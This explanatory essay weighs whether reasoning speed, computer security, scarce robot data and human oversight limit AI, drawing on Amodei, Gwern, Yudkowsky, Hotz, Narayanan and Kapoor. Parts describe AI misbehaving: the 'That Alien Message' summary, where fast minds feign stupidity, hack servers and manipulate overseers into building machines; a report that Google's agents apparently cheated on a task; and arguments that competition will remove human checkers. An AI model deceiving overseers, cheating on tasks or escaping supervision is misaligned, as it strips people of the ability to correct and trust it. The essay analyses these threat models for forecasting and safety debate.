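# Do security, latency and missing physical data limit AI? Reasoning speed, hacking, robot skill and human oversight

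## The four questions and the ideas needed to answer them

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how capable the systems will become and how much practical obstacles will hold them back. Computer chips have a top speed, and owners of important computers defend them. Recordings of physical work are scarce, and somebody usually has to check what an AI system has done. Forecasters who think these obstacles will soon be overcome expect very fast change once the systems are capable enough, while those who think the obstacles will last expect the same change to come slowly and unevenly.

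The dispute is about four questions. How fast can an AI system reason? Which well-defended computers can it break into? Can it learn physical skills, such as folding a shirt, from internet text and video, or does it need recordings made with real robots? And can it do a job on its own, or must people keep directing and checking it?

Most of the systems in dispute are language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of text. They can use this ability to answer questions, write software and work through problems.

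### Three kinds of limit

People who say AI "cannot" do something may mean any of three things, and arguments about AI often confuse the three.

A limit of principle exists when physics or a mathematical proof rules something out, so more money or time can't overcome it. For example, once you stir jam into rice pudding, no amount of stirring the other way will separate them.

A cost limit applies to things that are possible but expensive. Plenty of taxi drivers would take a passenger from Edinburgh to London, but almost everyone takes the train because the taxi fare is too high.

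A limit of delay applies to things that are possible but slow. For example, bread dough needs a couple of hours to rise, and hiring a second baker does not make it rise faster.

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is about what very capable AI could achieve. Amodei lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent system: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the unpredictability of some systems, human rules and habits, and physical law. Most of these make progress slower or more expensive. Cells grow at their own pace, so an experiment on them takes days or weeks. Particle physicists have more theories than they can test because accelerator data is scarce, and greater intelligence would help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

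Amodei also separates the short run from the long run. A constraint that looks hard today may loosen later, because intelligence can be used to find a way round it. Researchers might work out how to learn from cells in a dish what now takes an experiment on live animals. This seems right as far as it goes, and it is why it matters to separate cost and delay, which can shrink, from limits of principle, which can't. But Amodei calls his predictions guesses, and he doesn't say how fast the constraints will loosen or in what order, which is most of what a forecaster wants to know.

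Many real limits are mixtures, and customers can often trade one part, such as speed, for another, such as money. OpenAI's *Batch API* offers half price to customers who can wait up to 24 hours for their answers. The company's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* offers the opposite trade, with up to two and a half times the normal speed for twice the price, from the same model with the same intelligence. Within that range, the speed of an answer depends on what the customer pays. The shortage of robot recordings is similar, in that no law of nature prevents people from making more, but it takes money and time.

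### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so 100 tokens are roughly 75 words, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*.

Jin (2026), in *Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a clear account of what happens next. The model takes in the text so far and runs it through all its layers of calculation. One such run is a forward pass. It yields a probability for every token that might come next, and the system picks one of them, adds it to the text and starts another forward pass. In symbols, the probability of a whole text of n tokens is a product:

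P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, so the system cannot start on the fiftieth token until it has the forty-ninth. Generating n tokens therefore takes n sequential steps, however many chips are available.

The wait grows with the length of the text. A 1,500-word answer is about 2,000 tokens, which takes 20 seconds at 100 tokens per second. Many current models also produce a long stretch of reasoning first, which the customer pays for but does not see in the answer, so a one-line reply can follow thousands of hidden tokens.

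This step-by-step order is nearly a fundamental limit for the ordinary design, but it comes from the design rather than from physics, and engineers have found several ways to loosen it. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced the best known. A small, quick model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model then checks all the guesses in a single forward pass. This works because checking a proposed text, unlike producing one, does not have to go in order. The system keeps the guesses up to the first bad one, replaces that one and continues. Leviathan and colleagues generated text two to three times faster this way, with identical outputs.

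Jin instead trained models to mark which parts of an answer do not depend on each other. In a geometry problem that needs two coordinates and the distance formula, the model can write the coordinates and the formula at the same time, but the final calculation must wait for both. This made models 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast, with quality ranging from slightly better to about 7 percent worse. Diffusion models start from a blank text of fixed length and fill in many positions at each pass. Jin reports that their quality has tended to fall short of that of ordinary models unless they take many passes.

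"One token per forward pass" is a good rule with known exceptions, but none of them removes the wait when one reasoning step needs the result of another.

### Latency, throughput and serial speed

If a computer receives a thousand requests, works on them together and finishes them all after one second, it has produced a thousand answers per second, but each customer has still waited a full second.

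The thousand answers per second is the throughput, the work done per second across all requests. The one second is the latency, the delay between a request and its answer. Adding a second, identical computer doubles the throughput without changing the latency.

Language models behave like this for a physical reason, which *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) explains with a simple model of a single chip. To produce a token, the chip has to fetch the language model's parameters (the billions of numbers that make it up) from memory and do arithmetic with them. Fetching takes the same time for a hundred customers as for one, since one fetch serves them all, but the arithmetic grows with the number of customers. The chip does both at once, so the time per token is the time the slower one takes.

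For example, Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters, which fill about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision. Nvidia's H100 chip reads roughly 3.3 terabytes per second, so one fetch takes about 5 thousandths of a second, and a lone customer gets about 200 tokens per second. The chip can also do about a thousand trillion operations per second, and each token needs only 16 billion. It could therefore serve some 300 customers at once before the arithmetic took longer than the fetching. Each would still get about 200 tokens per second, while the chip produced around 60,000 in total. These are ideal figures for short texts, and actual speeds are lower, but the gap between one customer's speed and the chip's total output is real.

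Past that point, adding customers may still raise total throughput, but each customer gets tokens more slowly, as SemiAnalysis, a firm that tests AI hardware, warns readers of its benchmarks. An engineer describes this problem in CNCF's *Why goodput matters more than throughput for LLM serving* (2026). He had set an automatic search to find the best settings for a server, on the condition that the first token arrive promptly. The first token arrived after about 1.4 seconds, but he had set no condition on the tokens after that, and the search raised throughput by letting the gaps between them widen until the text visibly stuttered.

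So latency can mean the wait for the first token or for the whole answer, and a model may do well on only one of these. In mid-2026 Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* ranked Mercury 2 first for output speed, at 939 tokens per second, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite first for latency, at 0.35 seconds.

The relevant measure of how fast AI can reason is serial speed, the number of tokens per second a model can produce in one chain of thought, where each token depends on those before it. A few years ago, 10 tokens per second was good enough because people read at about that pace, according to Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a short companion to Erdil's paper, which Epoch AI also published. That speed was no longer enough once models began to reason at length before answering.

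Serial speed has risen a good deal since. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises its large customers more than 80 tokens per second from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced up to 750 from the same model, on special hardware and for a select group of customers. A chain of thought 100,000 tokens long takes nearly three hours at reading pace, about 21 minutes at 80 tokens per second, and a little over two minutes at 750. A thousand more machines running at 80 tokens per second would finish a thousand more such chains, but each would still take about 21 minutes. Extra machines are therefore very useful for work that divides into separate pieces, but not much use for a single long argument.

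### A break-in, step by step

The second question, about breaking into computers, needs four terms of its own. A real case shows all of them.

Equifax is an American company that keeps credit records on consumers. In 2017 attackers stole personal data on at least 145.5 million people from it. The US Government Accountability Office later reconstructed the events in *Data Protection* (2018). In early March 2017 a US government team publicly warned of a vulnerability in widely used website software. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the system's owners meant to forbid. Equifax used the software on the website where consumers could dispute their credit reports.

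A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. Equifax was installing one across the company, but it had sent the warning to its administrators using an out-of-date list, so the people responsible for that website never received it. The company scanned its network a week later, but the scan missed the flaw.

Within two days of the public warning, outsiders had already found the unpatched website and got in. They used an exploit, a working way of using a vulnerability, which came as ready-made software from an unknown source. They took nothing at that stage. In May attackers returned through the same website, which gave them a foothold, meaning access to one part of a network from which an attacker can try to go further. Because Equifax had not walled off its databases from one another, the attackers reached the 3 that served the website and 48 unrelated ones. Nobody at Equifax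 noticed for about 76 days.

A foothold is only the start of an intrusion, and the attacker may get no further. MITRE's *Initial Access*, an entry in a reference catalogue that security professionals use, notes that some footholds last while others stop working, for example when passwords change. A report that an AI system "broke into" a company may therefore mean that it got through a single entry point or that it reached everything inside.

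The Equifax breach also took little technical brilliance, since the flaw was public and the exploit already existed. The attack succeeded because the company's repair was slower, which was a limit of delay on the defender's side. GAO and the US standards agency NIST both count weak procedures as vulnerabilities, along with faulty software, so an out-of-date mailing list qualifies. Whether a system could exist with no flaws to find, perhaps because its makers had proved its software correct, is a separate question.

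### Agents, and why forecasts depend on the answers

An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. For example, an agent asked to repair a broken program might read the code, change something, run the tests and try again if they fail, without a person typing each instruction. The question of whether people can leave AI to work unsupervised is about agents, and the question about break-ins is largely about them too.

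Amodei imagines a future with millions of copies of a model, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed and able to spend days or weeks on a task by itself. At 100 times human speed, a year's worth of thinking would take less than four days. He adds that such a system might have to wait for the physical world or other software to respond.

Each limit, if real, removes part of that picture. Slow reasoning would mean that a long chain of work still takes weeks and that people could follow it as it happens. If well-defended computers resist hacking, an AI system, or a criminal using one, would not gain the power that comes from controlling other people's machines. If robots cannot learn from the internet, AI will still need people to build things, make repairs and run laboratories until someone collects the missing data. And if agents need constant checking, their work can go no faster than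 people can check it, and those people will be well placed to notice when something has gone wrong.

Some of these limits would delay the benefits of AI as well as the dangers. Amodei's example is a cure for cancer, which may need a series of experiments that no amount of intelligence can speed up. Delay can also give people time to respond, but it helps only if they use it. Equifax had two months between the public warning and the theft, and did not use them to prevent it.

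## The case that practical limits will soon give way

Some forecasters expect the practical limits on AI to matter for only a few more years. They accept that current systems can be slow, clumsy with physical objects and in need of checking, but attribute this to the present state of engineering. They argue that an AI system could think far faster than a person, which would let it learn more from each observation and so need less new data. Fast thinking would also make the skilled labour needed for hacking, which has always been scarce, cheap. In their view, once a system works quickly and makes few mistakes, a person who checks it mostly adds delay, so employers will stop paying for the checks.

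### Thinking faster than people

An AI could be much faster than a person without being any cleverer. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues this in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), writing that there is "no law of nature that human thought is a natural speed limit". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already called such a mind a speed superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his 2014 book, notes that the outside world would seem very slow to it.

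Gwern starts from a demonstration in which chips from the company Cerebras ran a Llama model at 1,500 tokens per second and finished a task in about a second and a half. He lists ten ways to go faster. Engineers could design a programming language that needs only a handful of tokens for what now takes hundreds. They could train models to leave dead ends out of their reasoning, or train a small model to imitate a large one. They could also build a chip with a single model's parameters wired permanently into its circuits. Gwern wouldn't be surprised if combining these methods cut the task to 10 milliseconds, which is 150 times faster and about as long as a virtual reality headset takes to redraw its picture.

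The 10-millisecond figure is a guess. Gwern doesn't estimate how much each improvement would contribute, and some of them, such as shrinking the model, can reduce quality. He also doubts that anyone will need complicated programs that quickly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use physics to estimate a larger speed advantage in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book about the danger of AI more intelligent than people. A transistor can switch billions of times per second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. At one billion switches per second, the ratio is ten million. Even if a computer needed a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike, it could still think 10,000 times faster than a person.

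This is an argument about what physics allows, and it seems sound as such. They say it is not a prediction of what it takes to simulate a neuron. But current language models don't work one transistor at a time. For each token, the models have to fetch billions of parameters from memory, so the calculation rules out a limit in principle but doesn't settle the cost or the delay.

On this view, speed matters most in competition. Gwern gives the example of a robot hand that needs very little intelligence to win rock-paper-scissors every time, because it uses a high-speed camera to see which shape the person is forming and responds before the throw is over. In high-frequency trading, a firm that is faster by a nanosecond may win most of the trades.

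### Learning a great deal from very little

The best-known argument about data is a short story, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, one star each second, and each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People read the changes as a string of bits. The flickering stops after a month and a half and 4,194,304 bits.

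The bits turn out to be a picture, a flat projection of a space with more dimensions than ours. Physicists have ten years to study it before the next one arrives. The second picture shows that objects in that space move, and the third shows how their motion changes. By the fifth, the physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

Thousands of years later, the humans can make out creatures with tentacles, who are trying to teach them the word "rock". The humans conclude that they live in a simulation on the creatures' computer and that the creatures aren't very bright, and they pretend to be stupid too. They talk their way on to the creatures' internet, break into some servers, and persuade one creature to mix together some vials that came in the post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which act for the humans in the creatures' world. All this takes half a billion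 years for the humans and three days for the creatures.

The humans stand for an AI, and the creatures stand for us. Half a billion years in three days means thinking about 60 billion times faster.

The story depends on several assumptions. The fast minds must have a long time to think between observations and be clever enough to use it. Their few observations must contain enough information to reveal the rules of the world that produced them. The minds must also be able to turn what they learn into power, which they can do in the story because the creatures own laboratories that follow instructions and computers with flaws.

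The argument depends mostly on the information in the observations. It doesn't need the enormous speed, since even at 10,000 times human speed, ten years of analysis would take about nine hours. But no amount of time or cleverness can extract a fact from data that doesn't contain it.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is such a limit. On average, one more bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity gives no information about it. But he argues that people are nowhere near the limit. Picking one hypothesis out of a million equally likely ones takes only about 20 well-chosen bits, and the first picture in the story has more than four million. His boldest claim is that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading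 hypothesis.

A physicist who writes as titotal disputed this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The first few frames of a falling apple are very informative, but the twenty-first adds little to the twentieth. The video also lacks key evidence. Two apples attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than another apple half a metre away pulls on it. To measure that kind of pull, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and an apparatus shielded from wind and vibration. One of the main reasons to prefer general relativity to Newton's theory came from centuries of telescope observations of Mercury.

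This seems right about the apple. But titotal agrees that an AI could derive the same laws from the same experiments much faster than people did. So a weaker version of the moral still holds, that people miss a lot in the data they already have.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend something like the weaker version in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They concede that even a very intelligent AI would sometimes have to wait for results, but argue that thinking can replace many experiments. A researcher may find the answer in old observations, as when Einstein's theory explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit before anyone photographed an eclipse to test it. Engineers who are unsure which of two theories is true can build a device that works either way. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, whose scientists kept finding ways round bottlenecks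 and finished two years early. That was a useful but modest saving on the planned fifteen years.

For robots, the hope is that an AI could learn most of what it needs from text, video and simulation, with few recordings of real robots at work. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, leans towards this side in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee. She thinks that humanoid robots are held back more by their "brains" than by their bodies. As with the apple, this hope depends on whether an AI can infer what its data leaves out. A video of someone picking up an egg, for example, shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press.

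### Too many ways in, too few attackers

The security argument starts from how easily skilled people already break into systems. The security practitioner Joshua Saxe writes in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that throughout his career, whenever his employers had testers attack their systems, the testers achieved their objectives "to an alarming degree". This was long before modern AI. Defenders of a large organisation have to protect thousands of programs, accounts and settings, while an attacker needs only one way in and can choose the weakest.

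On this view, many systems are open to a determined expert, but criminals haven't plundered more of them because few people have the skill, and those who have it spend their time elsewhere. Thomas and Erin Ptacek, in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), call this "a scarcity of elite attention". Experts will put up with tedious study to find a flaw in a web browser, which is a valuable and prestigious target, but hardly anyone does the same for dull software.

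*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) explains how AI could make more attacks profitable. Suppose that finding a flaw in a program costs $50,000 in expert labour, and that the program has 500 users from whom a criminal could steal $20 each. The attack would bring in only $10,000, so it isn't worth carrying out. If AI cuts the labour cost to $500, the same attack makes a profit of $9,500, even though the program is no less secure than before. Labour costs also keep attacks tailored to one person rare, and AI could make them common by cutting those costs.

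AI supplies the missing time directly. It supplies motivation indirectly, by giving the ability to attack to people who have a motive but never went through the training. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, makes this point in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026). In 1998 seven hackers told US senators that they could bring down the internet in half an hour. They were partly boasting, but any such attack took years of learning, and Schneier thinks that people who spend years learning a profession usually absorb its ethics too. According to *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an earlier article on his site, AI doesn't have to outdo the best hackers; it only has to excel at one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication.

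The argument is less convincing for attackers who are already skilled. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* reports a panel of experts on what holds attackers back. One panellist thought that government hackers mostly lack intelligence about their targets, not technique. Other attackers fear retaliation or prosecution, and one ransomware gang apologised after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital. An attack can also reveal the flaw it exploits, which defenders then repair. Easier access to expertise removes none of these restraints, though it may enable attacks by people who feel them less. Defenders can use AI too, and they have the advantage that they can search their software for flaws before releasing it.

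So the argument is strong for neglected software and ordinary companies, but weaker for the few systems that experts have attacked for years without success, because lack of attention can't explain why those attacks failed.

### Oversight as a passing stage

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, who then ran a charity evaluator, proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, suggesting a route and leaving a person to decide whether to take it. Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay he began in 2016, that people won't be content with this for long, because systems that act for themselves will outcompete those that don't.

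Part of the reason is arithmetic. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the time a job takes, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/*h* times faster. A trading firm whose human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision can at most double its speed while the supervisor stays. The person's share of the time also grows as the AI gets faster. Suppose an AI takes an hour to write a report and a person takes an hour to check it. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, it writes the report in 36 seconds, and the person accounts for 99 percent of the wait.

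Speed alone wouldn't justify removing someone who catches serious mistakes, but Gwern argues that people eventually stop catching them. His best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the programs proposed moves and the people picked among them. From about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

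Chess is a convenient case, though, because every game has a clear result, so players could find out when the human had stopped helping. A hospital or a law firm may not learn of a bad decision for years, so it would find it harder to tell whether its human reviewers were still useful. Gwern also accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the change, but says "the pressure will always be there".

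He adds that freedom to act makes a system better at learning as well as faster. A system that can choose which experiment to run next, or how long to think about a hard case, can learn more from the same effort than one that must use whatever data people give it.

### How the four claims fit together

Faster reasoning helps with all the other limits. It gives an AI more time to think about each observation and more attempts at breaking into each computer, and it makes the human checker the slowest part of the work. An AI that learns better should make fewer errors, which weakens the case for checking. An AI that people no longer supervise can collect its own data, and one that can break into other computers can get data and equipment that nobody meant to give it.

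However, some of these claims could be true even if others are false. Breaking into many ordinary systems can be split into separate tasks, so a thousand slow copies of a model could do it even if no single copy ever thinks much faster. Governments could also require human approval for some decisions, no matter how fast and reliable AI systems become.

The claim that poor physical skill limits AI is the easiest to answer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024) that AI could take over AI research without robots, since researchers do that work on computers. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought expects the physical economy to change later and more slowly than software, beginning with human workers who follow an AI's directions. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, think a superintelligence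 might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

Few people hold all four claims. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he thinks robots durable and cheap enough to replace people will take far longer. He and Cotra disagree about when AI will be self-sufficient, meaning that AI and robots could keep themselves running and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

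### What the view predicts

| Question | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Serial speed keeps rising many times over, in the most capable models as well as small ones | Speed levels off, or rises only in weaker models |
| Security | Agents get into well-defended systems as well as neglected ones, once someone pays for enough attempts | Some systems keep resisting, however much effort attackers buy |
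| Physical skill | Robots need fewer new recordings per task as the models that control them improve | The recordings needed per task stay about the same |
| Oversight | People check a shrinking share of the work, and in the end their corrections make it worse | Checkers go on catching serious errors, and employers go on paying them |

The view is vaguer about dates. Gwern gives no date for his 10 milliseconds, but the Ptaceks predicted that AI agents would drastically change the practice and economics of finding exploits "within the next few months". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage on his blog that April.

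## The case that practical limits will last

On 15 August 2023 the programmer George Hotz debated Eliezer Yudkowsky on YouTube, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as moderator. Hotz was known for hacking the iPhone and had founded a company that makes driver-assistance systems. He did not believe that an AI on a server farm could suddenly become powerful enough to kill everyone with microscopic machines, and he wanted extraordinary evidence for that claim. He did accept that an AI could improve its own design, and he thought AI might outdo people at every task within ten years, although fifty wouldn't have surprised him.

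### What Hotz and Yudkowsky disagreed about

Hotz (2023), in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, expected AI to gain on people slowly because human brains still do most of the world's computing. He estimated the capacity of all the world's machines at 2 zettaflops, or 2 × 10²¹ calculations per second, and that of all human brains at 160,000 zettaflops. Manufacturers were adding about 0.5 zettaflops a year, so he assumed that the machines' total would double every four years. At that rate, machines would need about 16 doublings, or more than 60 years, to catch up.

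This estimate is fragile because it depends on each brain doing about 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and nobody knows the right figure. If a brain does a twentieth of that, the machines catch up about 17 years sooner. Hotz also assumed that chip production would grow no faster than the existing stock. Yudkowsky objected that adding up brains is misleading, because people combine their thinking so badly that no team of humans, however well practised, could beat the chess program Stockfish.

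They disagreed about whether AIs would write software in formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check a proof that a program is correct. Hotz thinks people avoid these languages because a working program is harder to find in them, not because of some human weakness. He expects AIs to become better programmers than he is but still write bugs, because a programmer who writes none is working too slowly and will lose to competitors.

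Hotz and Yudkowsky made little progress in their argument about the physical world. Hotz said that designing microscopic machines was a very hard search problem, Yudkowsky kept asking why, and Hotz answered that it couldn't be done. When Hotz called self-copying machines a pipe dream, Yudkowsky pointed to bacteria. They also drew opposite lessons from AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Hotz stressed that it had learned from measured examples instead of working everything out from the laws of physics. Yudkowsky replied that it had used old examples and needed no new experiments. Both were right, because an AI can do a lot with existing measurements, but somebody has to have made them first.

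Hotz kept returning to dates, because people need to know when to act and because slow progress would give them time to make AI safe. Yudkowsky thought the endpoint was much easier to predict than the timing, and said that an AI needs only a large enough lead over people, however long it takes to gain one. So Yudkowsky's conclusion could hold even if Hotz was right about every delay, but it is little help in predicting the next ten years. Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, complained that the two men never picked one disagreement and discussed it until they resolved it.

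### Thinking is only one step in most work

Suppose a town takes six years to get a new bridge. The design takes six months, and the rest of the time goes on surveys, permits and pouring concrete. An AI that designs the bridge in a day saves almost six months, but one that designs it in a second saves only one day more. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and it also applies to a fast AI that has to wait for a human checker.

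*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Narayanan's slides of the same title divide this process into stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, a few people start using the products, and finally organisations and laws change to suit them.

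The electrification of factories shows how long the last stage can take. Owners gained little by just replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and changed how people worked, which took decades.

People can be slow to adopt software too. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor note that hardly anyone was using ChatGPT's "thinking" models nearly a year after their release. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose them automatically. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite obvious drawbacks and many attempts at reform. Slow adoption is therefore harder to overcome in some cases than in others.

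Some problems also stay hard however fast the thinker is. Hotz's example is AES, the standard method of encryption. A 128-bit AES key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried a trillion of them per second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. A computer a million times faster would still need ten trillion years. Hotz expects many other searches, including the one for microscopic machines, to be very hard too. But cryptographers designed AES to have no short cuts. AlphaFold found a short cut for predicting the shapes of proteins, which nobody designed to be hard to predict.

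This argument is strongest where the slow steps depend on physical materials or on people who have the right to refuse. It is weaker where the other steps also happen on a computer, as in much software research, because a faster AI can speed those up too. It is also weaker for new companies built around AI, which have no existing operations to reorganize.

### Vulnerabilities are mistakes, and people can remove mistakes

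Software vulnerabilities are avoidable, because a program has one only if somebody made a mistake or relied on a false assumption. Other people can find and correct the mistake. If no mistakes remain, even a superintelligence has nothing to exploit in that program. Researchers have already proved that seL4, a small operating-system core, does what its specification says. On this view, hired testers get into most organisations because the owners have left many mistakes in place.

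Defenders have also coped with a large improvement in attackers' tools before. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, give the example of fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no person could match, and anyone, including criminals, could download them. But defenders had better access to their own systems, so they got more out of fuzzers, and software became safer.

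Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that this was painful. In the internet's early years, a 15-year-old could bring down leading shopping sites. They expect attackers using AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, because these have much weaker defences than technology companies.

Hotz's remark about competition counts against his own side here. If programmers can't afford to write flawless code, they will keep adding new mistakes. Suppose they add 20 flaws to a product every year, and the owner then finds and removes half of those present. The number of flaws before each year's repairs settles at 40. If the owner removes 90 percent each year, it settles at about 22. Repairs alone can't bring it much lower, because programmers add another 20 flaws every year. To get close to zero, the company has to catch mistakes before it releases the code, which takes time and money.

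Software can be proved secure against hacking, but most owners may not pay for it. A proof also covers only the properties in its specification. It won't help if the hardware malfunctions or an administrator leaves a password in an unprotected file, and an attacker who cannot break the proved part can look for another way in.

### Text and video leave out force and touch

A video of someone opening a jar doesn't show how hard the fingers press. The person feels the pressure and adjusts it without thinking. In *The road to superintelligence*, Chace counts this kind of feedback among the things that people learn from and AI models lack. It includes touch, the sense of where one's limbs are, and the physical results of one's own actions.

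Written instructions leave out even more, because most people couldn't say how hard they grip a jar. So a robot's AI could study every text and video on the internet and still lack facts it couldn't work out, however intelligent it was. The roboticist Ken Goldberg has tried to measure this data gap.

Narayanan makes the broader claim in his slides that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. Practice in the physical world is slow, since a robot that drops a glass has to wait for someone to clean up before it can try again. Narayanan points to self-driving cars, which took decades to develop. But sceptics can overstate how long such progress will take. In the debate, Hotz cited his 2015 prediction that there would be no self-driving cars for ten years. By the time of the debate, driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco.

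Engineers can also recover some of the missing information. A sponge visibly dents when squeezed, a simulator can calculate forces, and sensors can record them directly. Chace even allows that an AI might become superintelligent without a body, though he thinks a body would make it easier for it to shape the world.

### People give AI power slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to change the world around it. A new accountant might be capable of running the firm, but the bank won't accept her signature until the partners authorise it. Similarly, a more intelligent model gains no power until somebody connects it to something and gives it permission to act. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people get their power mostly from tools, not from their biology. AI is one of those tools, so better AI also makes people more capable.

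Owners have good reason to be slow to give permission, because a system can do well in tests and badly in use. The essay's example is a program from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually means the doctor already suspects an infection.

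Narayanan and Kapoor therefore forecast that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, which means deciding what a system should do, limiting what it can reach, watching it and stepping in when it goes wrong. They compare this with the Industrial Revolution, after which many people operated machines to lift things instead of lifting them by hand.

Narayanan and Kapoor think competition will favour companies that keep control of their AI, because poorly controlled AI will make too many expensive mistakes to be good business. Gwern predicts the opposite, that competition will push out human checkers. Either could be right, depending on the job. A trading firm that loses money on every millisecond of delay may drop the checks, while a hospital that can be sued keeps them.

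The argument has two weak points. First, it is partly advice. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on the power of AI "are (and should be) external" to the systems, but people may ignore that advice and hand over permissions carelessly. Second, an AI that can break into computers doesn't have to wait for permission, so the argument that people will be slow to trust AI depends on the argument that software will be secure.

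### Revisions in 2026, and people who accept half the view

In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor still expected slow economic change, but they said attackers are an exception. A criminal doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator before using a new model. The harm criminals do will depend on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared.

They and three colleagues also accepted that there was growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks with little or no human help. They were responding to Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. But the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google didn't define what would have counted as human intervention. In an earlier run the agents had apparently cheated, so Google's staff added safeguards and ran the task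 again. Human supervision seems to have moved to the start of the job rather than disappeared.

A February 2026 paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others gives a reason to keep checking AI agents' work. They want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Suppose two agents each succeed at 90 percent of their tasks. If one always fails at the same kind of task, its user can give those tasks to a person, but if the other fails at random, someone has to check everything.

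Many people accept only part of this view, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider coherent because their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with them that AI will affect jobs slowly, but disagrees with them about risk in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) and in their exchange with him. He thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because even its developers can't foresee what dangerous abilities will emerge. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, also accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but rejects the claim that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

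### What would bear the view out

If these arguments are right, models could become ten times faster while the time needed to build a bridge or reorganise a hospital barely changes. Agents would find fewer and fewer flaws in well-maintained software, and a few carefully proved systems would stay secure however much attackers spent. Robots would improve roughly in proportion to the amount of physical practice people had recorded for them, and a bigger language model alone would help little. More people would work supervising AI, and companies that dropped supervision early would often bring it back.

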